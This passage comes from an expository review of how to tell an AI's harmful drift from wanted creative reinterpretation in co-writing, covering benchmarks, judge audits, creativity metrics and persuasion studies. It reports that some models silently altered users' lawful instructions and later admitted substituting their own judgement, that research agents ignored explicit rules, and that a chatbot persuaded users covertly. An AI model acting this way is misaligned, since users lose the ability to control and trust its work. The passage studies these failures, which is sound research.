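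Twenty-four people made posters promoting habits such as spending less time on phones. Most were from computing, and none had formal training in art or design. Each used HAICo for one poster task and ChatGPT for another, in varying order. Both systems ran on GPT-5 and OpenAI's image models.

| Measure | HAICo | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of finished posters (1 to 5) | 3.22 | 2.41 |
| Diversity of each person's posters (embedding distance) | 0.48 | 0.36 |
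| Distinct ideas explored | 2.88 | 2.04 |
| Requests for changes per idea | 1.56 | 2.94 |

All four differences were statistically significant. The posters' usefulness, meaning how well they promoted the intended habit, did not differ significantly, so there was no clear sign that the extra novelty made them less useful. Four of the five people who rated novelty and usefulness had also taken part in the study, although they didn't know which system had produced each poster.

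Wen and colleagues compared two whole systems, so they can't attribute these results to the modes alone. They did test one component separately, by giving GPT-5 the participants' opening prompts and asking for ideas under two different instructions. Telling it to make connections with distant subjects produced significantly more diverse ideas than simply asking for creative and diverse ideas.

The refining mode is more relevant to harmful drift. Ten participants said ChatGPT handled changes unpredictably, and four of them said it altered things they meant to keep. One resorted to adding instructions such as "do not change the previous elements, only add". Eleven found HAICo's menus easier or more controlled, but four complained that its images didn't always follow the options they had chosen.

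A refining mode can also propose changes beyond the request. In one example, the user asks HAICo to give the students in the background something more fun to do. One of the menus it offers sets the role of a cow elsewhere in the poster, with options such as friendly mascot and tour guide. It helps that the user can see this before the new image appears. But every menu comes with an option already selected, and a hurried user might accept it without looking. Wen and colleagues didn't measure how often either system lost something a participant wanted to keep.

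### Control over what?

A tool without a divergence setting can still let people undo everything the AI does. Singh and colleagues reviewed 62 papers from 2015 to 2023 on systems that make art, music, stories or games with people and sorted them by how much control the user had over the AI's contributions.

| Level | Meaning | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| None | The user can't alter or remove what the AI adds | 28 |
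| Limited | The user has some influence, within boundaries the AI sets | 16 |
| Full | The user can alter or remove anything the AI adds | 18 |

The size of the first group may not reflect bad design, since it includes systems for improvised music and dance, where nobody can take back a step. The review covers work from before most of today's assistants existed and leaves out academic writing and software, so its proportions don't describe current products.

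People in several of the reviewed studies wanted more control, and some would have given up part of a tool's expressive range to get it. But the memorial writer already had full control in the sense that she could reject any draft or restore any paragraph, and her writing still lost its grief because she didn't notice the change. Singh and colleagues also cite research suggesting that people who feel more in control are more confident in the outcome. That confidence is welcome if they have checked the work, but it could discourage them from checking.

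*MOSAAIC* (Issak, Rezwana and Harteveld, 2025) divides control into three parts, based on a review of 172 papers. Autonomy is the freedom to choose creative actions. Initiative is the ability to contribute without waiting for a request, and authority is the power to make decisions and direct the work. The human or the AI can hold each of these, or they can share it.

Two of the researchers applied the framework to six systems, which they chose partly because they already knew them. They judged that ChatGPT users hold the initiative and the authority but share autonomy with the AI. This fits the memorial writer. She made every request and could refuse every draft, but when she asked for a quicker middle, the AI chose which scenes to shorten. More initiative or authority for her would have changed nothing, but giving the AI less autonomy might have helped, for example by making it ask which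 scenes to cut.

One of the six systems, the drawing program Reframer, has a slider that controls how much the AI's output varies. Issak and colleagues still judged that the human holds all the autonomy, because Reframer follows the user's prompt wherever the slider is set. Varying the output is therefore different from being free to change direction, and a single slider labelled "creativity" could lead users to confuse the two.

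Issak and colleagues suggest that designers could offer a separate slider for each part of control. A scientist leaving a research agent to work overnight might give it a lot of initiative, so that it starts the next experiment unprompted, moderate autonomy over how to run it, and no authority to change the question. These settings are much clearer than "be 60% creative", but she couldn't use them to tell the agent that tree search has to stay in the experiment.

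### What a setting permits

When a writer chooses a setting, she gives the AI a kind of permission, and a record of her choice can help settle whether a change was authorised. If she selects "light edits only" and the AI adds a band of smugglers, it has gone too far. The AI may add a locked chest, however, if she has selected "surprise me".

Allowing changes doesn't mean endorsing the result, though. The memorial writer might choose "surprise me" because the dialogue is dull, without meaning to let the AI alter her keeper's grief for the wife who haunts him. The record would include her permission for large changes, but not which changes she meant to allow.

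A strict limit on size has the same gap. Let $w_0$ be the reference point, $w_t$ the current work, $d$ the permitted amount of change and $K$ the set of commitments. A size limit and a lock on named commitments then require different things:

$$\text{size limit: } \text{distance}(w_0, w_t) \le d \qquad\qquad \text{lock: } w_t \text{ satisfies every } k \in K$$

Changing "roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent" would pass almost any size limit, even though it breaks a commitment to report the measurement's precision. A tight limit would rule out replacing the armchair with a rail, which keeps the commitment that the person can stand up without help. Lowering the limit $d$ would block the rail long before it blocked the one-word change.

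The choice of $w_0$ matters too. Suppose a tool lets the AI rewrite up to a tenth of the previous draft each round. If it rewrites a different tenth each time, it can replace the whole story in ten rounds without exceeding the limit. Measuring from the first draft would prevent this, but would also stop the writer who loved the chest from following it very far unless she raised the limit.

Temperature doesn't impose even this kind of limit. A model at a low temperature can still rewrite every sentence if its most likely response is a complete rewrite.

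Permission can also go out of date. A writer may choose an adventurous mode in round two, while looking for a plot, and forget about it by round ten, when she only wants the commas fixed. A useful record would show when she chose the setting and which part of the work she meant it for.

### Locking a commitment

An alternative to such a setting is to specify what must stay the same and leave the rest open. Some of these requirements are easy to enforce. A program can compare a quotation with the original letter by letter and reject any draft that changes it, or check that a chair's seat is at least 45 centimetres high. Tanagra's rule against changing what its user has placed is also easy to enforce.

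A request typed into a chat is weaker than a setting the interface enforces, because it works only if the model follows it. The HAICo participant who wrote "do not change the previous elements" was asking for a lock, but the interface had no way to enforce one. Adding the request to a list of active requirements would keep it in view, but a model could still ignore it, as Kirgis and colleagues' research agents ignored explicit rules.

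Locking the wrong thing gives false reassurance. The smuggler story could keep a locked sentence about the drowning word for word and still change the death's role in the story, which is what the memorial writer wants to protect. A lock on that role would be only as reliable as the reader or model judge checking it.

A lock can still allow creative reinterpretation if the person can release it. Suppose both writers lock "the story is an elegy for the keeper's wife", and the AI is about to build the plot around the chest. It has to stop and ask, so it doesn't need to know in advance which writer it is working for. The writer who loves the chest explicitly decides to release the lock and carries on, while the memorial writer refuses and the story keeps its grief.

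But the question has to show what would be lost. A writer is likely to say yes quickly to "Allow plot changes?" but can judge a specific change, such as "This version reduces the wife's death to one sentence." If the tool asks too often, people will also learn to agree without reading, so it makes sense to lock only a few commitments.

A writer could combine both controls by locking the wife's place in the story and choosing the most adventurous mode for everything else. The AI could then try a storm, a stranger or a different narrator without giving up the elegy. But suppose the writer also wanted the keeper to stay silent about his loss and didn't think to lock that. The adventurous mode would make the AI more likely to give him a speech about it, and she might check less carefully because she trusted the lock.

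## How well do existing tests separate the two?

If a writer locks the keeper's silence, something has to check whether he speaks in each draft. Researchers have built several kinds of test that could help. Each relies on a comparison, which determines what losses the test can find and what wanted changes it will flag by mistake.

### Measuring the amount of change

A program can compare a draft with its reference point by computing an embedding for each, $u$ and $v$, and then their cosine similarity:

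$$\text{sim}(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

The embedding distance is usually one minus this number, so two identical texts have a distance of zero. A simple drift test raises an alarm when the distance passes a threshold.

Suppose the first draft of the lighthouse story contains the sentence "The keeper never forgave the sea for taking his wife." Revising it to "The keeper soon forgave the sea for taking his wife" keeps nine of the ten words but reverses the point of the story. Another revision, "To the end of his life he blamed the water in which she had drowned," preserves the grief even though it shares only the words "the" and "his" with the original.

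An embedding model captures more than shared words, but it would probably still place the one-word reversal closer to the original than the faithful paraphrase. Say the distances are 0.03 for the reversal and 0.25 for the paraphrase. A threshold of 0.1 passes the reversal and flags the paraphrase, while a threshold of 0.02 flags both. No threshold flags only the reversal, because the harmful change is the smaller one. If the whole story were embedded at once, changing one word would shift the distance even less.

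Kaliutau cites a 2026 study of writing style that relied partly on embedding similarity to confirm that its rewrites meant the same thing as the originals. Embedding distance is more useful for finding where a text changed a lot, so that a person can reread those drafts.

### Editing there and back

DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that Microsoft researchers released in April 2026, measures loss without needing a correct answer for each edit. It gives a model a document and an instruction that can be reversed, then gives a fresh session of the model the result and the opposite instruction. For example, a theatre's list of props might be split into one list per act, with a note of the original order, and then merged again. If $s$ is the original document, $x^{\rightarrow}$ the edit and $x^{\leftarrow}$ its inverse, the model $M$ produces

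$$t = M(s;\, x^{\rightarrow}), \qquad \hat{s} = M(t;\, x^{\leftarrow})$$

A perfect editor would return the original $s$, so any meaningful difference between $s$ and the actual result $\hat{s}$ is an unrequested loss. The benchmark covers 52 kinds of work, from Python code to recipes and music notation. For each kind, a program breaks the document into its parts and scores how well they were preserved, ignoring layout differences. The main experiment chains ten round trips, or 20 edits.

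| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7% | 74.4% | 66.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 90.8% | 69.9% | 60.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9% | 62.2% | 49.5% |

The leading models in the test, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, lost an average of 25% of the content after 20 edits. Scores were already rising fast, as GPT-4o, released 16 months before GPT-5.4 by the researchers' count, kept only 14.7% of the content. Several generations of models have come out since the test. Results also varied by type of document, and Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* puts the loss in Python work at under 1% for strong models.

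About 80% of the total loss came from sudden drops, in which a single round trip lowered the score by at least ten points. Between these drops, the models often reproduced the document almost perfectly. Stronger models had fewer drops and had them later. A check after every edit could therefore catch much of this damage, but it might miss the kind of change in the memorial writer's story, which lost its grief in steps that each looked harmless. Leading models were more likely to garble content than to delete it, so a document could keep its full length and still be wrong.

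Image models did far worse in a smaller version of the experiment. After 20 edits, the best of nine scored about 30%, so a client revising armchair sketches with such a model has good reason to check the seat's dimensions after each edit.

The researchers also tested whether general-purpose measures could replace their specialised scoring programs. They compared how each measure and the scoring programs ranked 9,851 of the reconstructed documents, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. GPT-5.4, used as a judge, had a correlation of 0.63. This fell to 0.47 when the researchers kept only documents within 20% of the original's length, which removes the obvious failures. Simple measures of shared text and one of the embedding models had correlations of about 0.40.

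The measures based on shared text penalized harmless rewording, while embeddings and model judges gave high scores to documents that closely resembled the original but contained serious errors. The example of the keeper and the sea shows this second weakness.

Round trips measure only harmful drift because they leave out every edit that could count as creative reinterpretation. Someone who asks for a list to be split and then merged wants nothing else to change. The benchmark excludes requests like "Make this recipe more appealing" because many results would be acceptable, and no instruction would turn all of them back into the original recipe. It also excludes turning an elegy into a mystery. If the writer asked for the elegy back, she would get a new one, and its differences from the first could be improvements.

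A model can also score well on a round trip by carrying out only part of the first edit, which leaves less to undo. A model judge classified about 17% of the steps it checked as partial attempts at the instruction, so the scores may be slightly too high. Microsoft also points out that the measure of loss doesn't cover whether the model completed the task or satisfied the user, and that commercial products can reduce the loss with extra checks. Every edit starts in a fresh session with clear instructions, so the benchmark doesn't test what happens when a user's wishes develop over a long conversation.

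### Planting a change on purpose

Another way to get a known answer is to plant a harmful change and see whether a judge finds it, as Kaliutau did in the audit of model judges described earlier. In the table, "bare" passages are altered only by the planted change, while "rewritten" passages also have new wording around it.

The table shows how often each judge wrongly approved the altered claim, out of the verdicts it returned in a usable form.

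| Judge | Bare | Rewritten | Rewritten, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |

On passages where a judge gave usable verdicts on both versions, rewriting raised wrongful approvals by 23 (GLM) to 60 (DeepSeek) percentage points. No judge approved a bare version but rejected its rewrite. The checklist cut wrongful approvals of the rewrites by 24 (GLM) to 76 (DeepSeek) points. Some comparisons had more missing verdicts than Kaliutau had planned to allow, but no possible set of those verdicts would reverse the direction of any effect.

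GLM and Qwen caught almost every edit made on its own, so they could recognise the change, but they still missed it when the surrounding sentences were rewritten too. In 13 of the 27 cases where Qwen wrongly approved a change, its explanation included both the original word and the replacement. This is a problem for long projects because an AI that revises a story or a paper usually rewrites the surrounding text as well.

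The checklist results are harder to interpret because a judge might get credit for catching the planted change when it rejected the passage for a different one. Under the checklist, the judge must reject a passage for any added or dropped proposition or any change in certainty, even if the overall message is the same. In a review of 24 of the rewrites, 20 seemed to contain another shift in meaning besides the planted one, though the planted change was still clear in 22.

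A judge that rejected everything would score perfectly in the last column of the table. The harmless versions with a changed heading rule exclude that extreme case, but the audit included no faithful full paraphrases, so it didn't measure how often a judge wrongly rejects them. A test for allowing good revisions and stopping bad ones should measure this as well as how often the judge rejects bad revisions.

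For creative work, the checklist is too strict even when a judge applies it correctly. The scene with the locked chest adds a proposition to the story, so a judge following the checklist must reject it, along with the rail and the vibrating wristband. The checklist suits a copy-edit of a research paper, where the author has already decided what to claim. For a story in progress, a better checklist would list the few commitments the story must keep and allow other additions.

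Planted changes are also harmful only by assumption. In a real paper, "exactly" might replace "roughly" because the author has taken a better measurement.

### Changes the AI doesn't mention

A test can check whether the AI told the user about a change, whatever its size. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) gave 15 models the same 145 business tasks, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated or writing a staff policy. The instructions were lawful and clear. A model could disagree with them, but it had to keep its suggestions separate from the main draft. It failed if it weakened or altered an instruction without flagging the change.

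Claude Opus 5.5 did this in 42.8% of the tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%. The other 13 models averaged 5.8%, with Gemini 4 Neon the highest at 13.8%. The gap was widest in areas such as law, personnel and healthcare. AlShikh then challenged Claude about 65 of these changes, and in about three quarters of them Claude acknowledged that it had substituted its own judgement.

Some of the altered terms may have been better than the ones requested, but the test excludes this by design because a user can't endorse a change they don't know about. Disclosure therefore matches the definition of harmful drift more closely than any measure of the change's size. An AI would pass if it proposed the wristband and explained that it had dropped the loudspeakers, but would fail if it turned the loudspeakers down without telling the user.

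A disclosure test works best when there is a clear instruction to compare with the draft. The memorial writer asked for a quicker middle and then for a friend for the keeper, and the AI followed both requests, so it had no override to report. To protect her, it would have had to tell her about a side effect, such as "the wife now appears in only two scenes". Disclosure can also fail if a hurried user doesn't read it.

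### Scoring creativity

Since creative reinterpretation is the kind of departure people want to keep, it might seem possible to recognise it by its creativity. A high score would mean reinterpretation and a low one drift. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, compared four automatic measures that could supply such a score:

- The Creativity Index is based on how much of a text consists of word sequences that don't appear on the web.
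- Perplexity is a measure of how surprising a language model finds the text.
- Syntactic templates are common patterns of parts of speech, such as article, adjective, noun, verb. A text that uses fewer of them counts as more original.
- A model judge scores the ideas against written criteria, with different criteria for each field.

For a text of $N$ tokens, where the model gave token $i$ a probability of $p_i$, perplexity is

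$$\text{PPL} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

If every token had a probability of one in eight, the perplexity would be 8. Ending the lighthouse story with "soundless" instead of "bright" would raise the perplexity, but so would a typing error.

The researchers tried the measures on three collections of texts, each split into a more creative and a less creative half. For writing, they compared stories by people with stories by language models. For problem-solving, they compared unconventional uses of everyday objects with conventional solutions. For research, they compared accepted and rejected submissions to a machine learning conference, matched for soundness and presentation. The table lists the average for the more creative half first.

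| Measure | Writing | Problem-solving | Research ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity Index (higher is more creative) | 0.72 / 0.53 | 0.76 / 0.75 | 0.71 / 0.71 |
| Perplexity (higher is more creative) | 7.03 / 7.36 | 13.98 / 14.11 | 8.62 / 8.50 |
| Texts with a common template (lower is more creative) | 77.3% / 96.7% | 38.7% / 31.9% | 54.6% / 63.2% |
| Model judge (higher is more creative) | 2.69 / 2.02 | 3.02 / 2.60 | 2.84 / 2.85 |

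The Creativity Index separated the two kinds of story but not the solutions or the papers. It measures unusual wording, and a new idea often comes in ordinary words. The size of the gap it finds can also change by a factor of two depending on the length chosen for the word sequences.

Perplexity hardly separated the two halves in any of the three fields (stories, solutions and papers). Their scores overlapped heavily, and for stories and solutions the slight difference was in the wrong direction. The template measure did separate the stories, but unconventional solutions used more templates than conventional ones. On the papers, another version of the measure gave the rejected ones slightly better scores.

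The model judge did best overall but couldn't separate accepted papers from rejected ones. Lu and colleagues report that when the judge scored the same text three times, its answers were consistent only 40% of the time, and that small changes to the prompt affected the result.

Some of these failures may come from the labels. When people compared random pairs from the collections, they agreed with the label 73% of the time. For stories, "creative" only means that a person wrote the story, so a measure could do well by recognising AI prose. If a writer used such a measure on a draft she had written with an AI, a low score might only reflect how many of the sentences the AI wrote.

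Using several measures together doesn't produce a general creativity score either. *CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 language models on eight tasks, including short stories, unusual uses for a bottle, and programming problems that ban common techniques. It scored quality, novelty and diversity separately. Models that did well on novelty in one task often did no better, or did worse, on other measures. The largest models led smaller ones by about 15% in writing and reasoning but had no significant advantage in divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different ideas. A team choosing a model to suggest plot twists would learn little from its novelty score in mathematics.

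Hou and colleagues checked their model judges against human ratings, so the judges' scores may be more reliable than an untested judge's. But even a perfectly accurate creativity score couldn't separate reinterpretation from drift, because the smuggler story would get the same score for both writers, and a high score might make the loss harder to notice.

### What each test can find

The table also includes three tests from earlier sections.

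| Test | What it compares | What it detects | What it misses or wrongly flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding distance | A draft and its reference point | Large changes in content | Misses small reversals of meaning and flags faithful paraphrases |
| Round trips (DELEGATE-52) | A document before and after an edit and its inverse | Content lost during routine editing | Can't assess edits that have no inverse |
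| Planted changes (Kaliutau) | A judge's verdict and a known change | Judges that overlook altered claims | Doesn't show how many good revisions a judge would reject |
| Disclosure (AlShikh) | Clear instructions and what the AI wrote | Instructions changed without notice | Misses side effects of requests that the AI followed |
| Creativity scores | A text and a general standard of originality | Unusual wording and sometimes unusual ideas | Misses the loss of anything the writer wanted kept |
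| Human revision as a baseline | An AI's revision and the author's own | Changes the author would probably not have made | Flags changes the author might have welcomed |
| IntentFlux | A result and the requirements still in force | Stale intent | Misses losses that nobody wrote down as requirements |
| *TASTE* | A judge's choice and experts' choice | Poor judgement of research proposals | Doesn't show which proposal would have worked |

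Some of these tests could catch what others miss. Embedding distance could pick out the paragraphs that have changed most, while a judge with a short list of commitments checks the whole text for small reversals. But neither would detect that the writer had changed her mind about the elegy, and running two tests produces more false alarms than running one unless both must flag the same change.

### When most alarms are false

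How much a writer can trust a test's flags depends on both the test's accuracy and how common harmful drift is in her work. Suppose a long project contains 200 departures, 40 of them harmful and 160 that she wants. If a test flags 32 of the harmful departures and 48 of the wanted ones, 40% of its flags are correct.

| | Harmful | Wanted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 32 | 48 | 80 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 112 | 120 |
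| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

The test catches 80% of the harm and flags only 30% of the wanted changes, which sounds respectable. Yet 48 of its 80 alarms, or 60%, are false. If $h$ is the share of departures that are harmful, $c$ the share of harmful ones that the test catches and $f$ the share of wanted ones that it flags, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are false} = \frac{(1-h)f}{hc + (1-h)f} = \frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.3} = 0.6$$

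If only 10 of the 200 departures were harmful, the same test would catch 8 of them and flag 57 wanted ones, so 88% of its alarms would be false. In the paired audit, two of the three passages in each set were bad. With that mix, only about 16% of the test's alarms would be false, although the test would be no better. The audit's passages were also chosen as clear test cases, and Kaliutau notes that estimating how often these errors occur in practice would require samples from real editing systems.

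Overall accuracy can mislead as well. The test classifies 144 of the 200 departures correctly, or 72%. A test that never raised an alarm would catch no harm, yet it would classify 160 of the 200 correctly, or 80%.

By the same arithmetic, the share of alarms that are false depends on how often judges with a checklist reject good paraphrases. Suppose such a judge catches all 40 harmful departures. If it also rejects 10% of the wanted ones, about GLM's rate with changed headings, it raises 16 false alarms, which are 29% of its total. If it rejects half of them, it raises 80, or two thirds of the total. The audit's results are compatible with either rejection rate.

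A test with many false alarms can still be worth using. In the first example, the writer reviews 80 departures instead of 200 and finds 32 of the 40 that would have done harm. If she fixes all 32, the test is worth using as long as one harmful change would be worse for her than two and a half interruptions. This is almost certainly the case for a paper about to go to a journal or a story for a memorial. The test may not be worth using during an afternoon of trying out plots, particularly if some of the 48 false alarms persuade her to drop an idea she would have come to love.

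## Could any evaluation separate them in principle?

Better tests would lower these error rates, but a test that uses only the texts would still make mistakes. The two lighthouse writers start with the same first draft and end with the same twelfth draft, so a program that compares those drafts by a fixed rule has to give both writers the same verdict. A verdict of reinterpretation would be wrong for the memorial writer, and a verdict of drift would be wrong for the writer who loved the chest.

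### The limit set by identical texts

Suppose an evaluator has 100 departures that the texts give no way to tell apart, and the authors wanted 70 of them. A test that approves all 100 is right 70 times, and one that rejects all 100 is right 30 times. Mixing the two verdicts at random doesn't help. If the test approves each departure with probability $q$, the number it can expect to get right is

$$70q + 30(1-q) = 30 + 40q$$

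This is highest when $q = 1$, so no such test can be right more than 70% of the time on average. A more capable model reading the same drafts would have the same limit, because it would still lack information about the authors.

Most collections of work also contain departures that are easier to judge. If $w_g$ is the share of all departures that fall into an indistinguishable group $g$, and the authors wanted a share $p_g$ of that group, then

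$$\text{best possible accuracy} = \sum_g w_g \max(p_g,\ 1-p_g)$$

Suppose the evaluator adds 100 departures in which an AI changed "roughly" to "exactly" before a measurement, and the authors wanted only two of them. A test that rejects all 100 is right 98 times, which raises the highest possible accuracy across all 200 departures to 84%. Text alone is therefore good evidence about a change when nearly all authors would agree on it.

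The most accurate rule may not be the best one to use. In the original group, approving everything lets through 30 harmful changes, and rejecting everything blocks 70 wanted ones. If approving a harmful change does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as blocking a wanted one, rejecting everything does less damage, although it is wrong more often. That policy could suit a tool for editing legal contracts, but it would have rejected the chest that the writer loved.

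### Adding decisions and reasons

An evaluator can tell the two writers apart from the chat history, since one tells the AI to follow the chest and the other asks only for small changes. Suppose the evaluator checks whether each of the 100 authors explicitly decided on the change, then asks the rest for their reasons. This table uses invented figures to show how such evidence can raise the ceiling.

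| Evidence | Wanted and unwanted departures | Most a test can get right |
|---|---|---|
| Texts only | 70 wanted, 30 unwanted | 70 |
| Texts and decisions | Explicit decision: 48 wanted, 2 unwanted. No decision: 22 wanted, 28 unwanted | 76 |
| Texts, decisions and reasons | Explicit decision: 48 wanted, 2 unwanted. Specific reason only: 18 wanted, 2 unwanted. Neither: 4 wanted, 26 unwanted | 92 |

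More evidence can't lower the ceiling, because a test doesn't have to use it. But it raises the ceiling only if it changes the best verdict for some group. If the authors who made a decision had wanted 40 of 50 departures and the others had wanted 30 of 50, approving everything would still be the best policy, and the ceiling would stay at 70.

Real records are harder to interpret. In their interviews, Bhat and colleagues replayed each writing session from logs that recorded every suggestion and whether the writer accepted it. They paused at these moments to ask what the writer had been thinking. One participant read each suggestion in full for the first few sentences, then came to trust the assistant and pressed the tab key without reading to the end. Another thought of suggestions as "more like a default". In such cases, a log would record an acceptance even if the writer had hardly made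 a decision.

The reasons people give can also mislead. One participant denied being influenced, saying they had chosen not to use some of the suggestions. Replaying the session sometimes revealed more. After reviewing theirs, the participant who had planned to dwell on the positives recognised that the suggestions had been geared towards fake news, mental health and harassment, which had not been part of the plan.

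### Can the author's endorsement settle it?

The test closest to the definition of creative reinterpretation is to show the author what changed and ask whether they approve. But the author's judgement may have changed during the work, sometimes for good reasons, since writers often discover what they mean by writing. One of Bhat and colleagues' participants said that they wouldn't have thought of misinformation or hate speech by themselves, and that the suggestions helped to "kickstart that thought". An evaluation based only on the author's original plan would reject every such discovery.

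But an AI can also change the question a writer is answering. Bhat and colleagues describe a shift from "What do I think about this?" to "Do I agree with this suggestion?" Several participants found the second question easier because they only had to judge an existing sentence. If an endorsement check shows writers a finished paragraph to approve, they are answering the easier question again.

The suggestions also influenced the sentences that people wrote themselves. In the logs, the odds that a topic appeared in an essay were 3.97 times as high when the writer had seen at least one suggestion about it. If one writer in five would otherwise have covered a topic, about one in two would cover it after seeing a suggestion. The odds that people wrote about the topic in their own words were 1.65 times as high. The suggestions responded to what people had already typed, so part of this association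 may reflect topics they were going to cover anyway. However, people with a supportive assistant also wrote about different topics from people with a critical one, broadly in line with what each assistant tended to suggest.

Writing with an AI assistant can change people's opinions as well as their text. The experiment that produced the logs, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), also found a shift in the attitudes people expressed in a survey afterwards. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* confirmed this in two experiments with 2,582 people. Their attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, and most of them didn't notice its bias or its influence. The effect was stronger than when people saw the suggestions as static text, so writing with the assistant had an effect beyond that of reading its arguments.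 According to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*, attitudes shifted even among people who used none of the suggested text, an influence that a record of accepted suggestions would miss.

Warning people before or after they wrote didn't reduce the effect. Warnings may work better in conversation. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), some participants read a general warning before talking to a model that tried to change their views, and the warning helped protect them. This may be because people in a conversation can still recognise an argument as the AI's, while people writing with an AI turn its argument into their own sentences. The experiments don't test this explanation.

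Writers can even approve of the less faithful text more often. Röttger and colleagues tried to stop AI paragraphs from making writers' political opinions look more extreme. For each writer, their system generated several paragraphs and selected the one it predicted readers would see as closest in stance to the writer's own text. This cut the distortion from 7.4 to 3.4 points on a 100-point scale, but writers then preferred the AI's paragraph to their own in only 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%. The selected paragraphs also made the writers sound less clear and confident, which probably explains the drop. A developer who trained an assistant only to win approval would therefore have a reason to leave the distortion in.

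### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Unlike these experiments, a large field trial suggests that people's judgement can still be useful as evidence after long use of an AI. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), 3,160 people used a custom chatbot for four weeks before the trial began. For the next eight weeks, one randomly chosen group used a version that quietly argued against their existing view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Their attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about one percentage point of support for a proposed policy. Among people from another group, a single openly persuasive conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

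The hidden version had few chances to persuade. It brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people never encountered the subject. When it did, the sentences naming basic income totalled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open version. But low exposure explains only part of the difference. Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations on people who encountered the intended argument because of the hidden instruction, which is less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect.

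The trial is good evidence that a chatbot can't easily reshape people's politics through passing remarks. It is weaker evidence about co-writing, where the AI contributes directly to the work that the author will judge. In a more relevant side experiment from the same project, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some of them a favourable view and others a balanced one. The favourable version shifted attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and a difference of 0.101 remained three weeks later. If the writer's taste behaves similarly, twelve rounds of hopeful drafts might shift it, and part of that shift might later fade. But taste in fiction could be more or less stable than opinions about social media.

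Influence alone can't disqualify an endorsement, because teachers and editors change writers' tastes too. A stricter test would be whether the writer still approves once she knows how the change came about, but her answer might not reveal much. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people selected a book and could later keep it or take a cash bonus. After a debriefing message, the share who kept the book fell by only 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the experimental condition. The small drop could mean that most of them really wanted the book, or that the debriefing came too late to undo the persuasion.

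### When does a revision change the subject?

Philosophers have a related dispute about revising concepts. Rudolf Carnap recommended replacing vague everyday concepts with more exact ones, as when zoologists adopted a concept of fish that excluded whales. P. F. Strawson objected that this fails to answer the questions people had asked using the old concept. Sundell (2020), in *Changing the Subject*, summarises the general complaint that answering a question about Fs with a claim about Gs changes the subject. *On Strawson's critique of explication as a method in philosophy* (2020) treats the usual short version as unfair to Strawson's full critique, but the short version is the relevant one for the lighthouse story, in which the memorial writer asked for a story about grief and received one about smugglers.

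Herman Cappelen replies that people can keep talking about the same topic while the meaning of a word changes. *Conceptual Engineering, Topics, Metasemantics, and Lack of Control* uses the example of "family". Its meaning can shift over time, yet people who used the word before and after the shift can still disagree about families. Cappelen rejects the idea that some feature must stay the same throughout. He thinks the stages belong together largely because they are causally linked. Whether the topic has survived also depends partly on what people in the conversation make of it, and on the interests of whoever is interpreting them.

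Each draft of the lighthouse story grew out of the one before, whichever writer asked for it, so an evaluator could separate the two cases by people's interests but not by causal links. The writer who loves the chest might call the last draft the same story with a better plot, while a mourner at the memorial would say the subject had changed. On Cappelen's view, both could be right relative to their own interests, so the evaluator would first have to decide whose interests count.

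Another reply appeals to function. *The Revisionist's Rubric* (2018) argues that a concept survives revision if it can still do its job. A similar rule works well for the client with weak knees. The job is to help someone stand up, which the rail does and the lowered armchair doesn't. It also works for the memorial, where the story's job is to help people mourn. But the writer who loves the chest started with an elegy too. If the story's job was to mourn the wife, the last draft fails, and the rule wrongly flags a change the writer chose.

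Cappelen makes a similar objection to the functional reply, pointing out that people may revise a concept in order to change its function. The rule is reliable only while the purpose stays the same, much as Wiggins's verdicts depend on fixed standards.

McPherson and Plunkett (2021), in *Topic Continuity in Conceptual Engineering and Beyond*, treat continuity as a matter of degree with several dimensions. These include whether people can still communicate smoothly, discuss what mattered in the old use of a word, and draw the same kinds of inference. The interests of the people involved determine how much each dimension counts and how much continuity is enough.

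The same approach can produce opposite verdicts on one story. Suppose the last draft scores 0.9 for keeping the lighthouse and its keeper, and 0.1 for keeping the importance of the wife's death. The writer who loves the chest gives these weights of 0.8 and 0.2, while the memorial writer gives them 0.1 and 0.9:

$$0.8(0.9) + 0.2(0.1) = 0.74, \qquad 0.1(0.9) + 0.9(0.1) = 0.18$$

If continuity requires a score of 0.5, the subject stays the same under one writer's weights but changes under the other's. The weights aren't in the drafts, so this approach still can't separate cases whose texts are identical.

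A change of subject also isn't necessarily harmful. McPherson and Plunkett stress that continuity is only one thing to want from a revision, and that breaking it is sometimes right. The writer could agree that the chest changed her subject and still be glad. *The Old Problem Problem* (2026) discusses the reverse worry, that a revision may keep the subject and still not solve the original problem. For example, the armchair with the lowered seat is still an armchair, but the client can't get out of it.

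### A partial test

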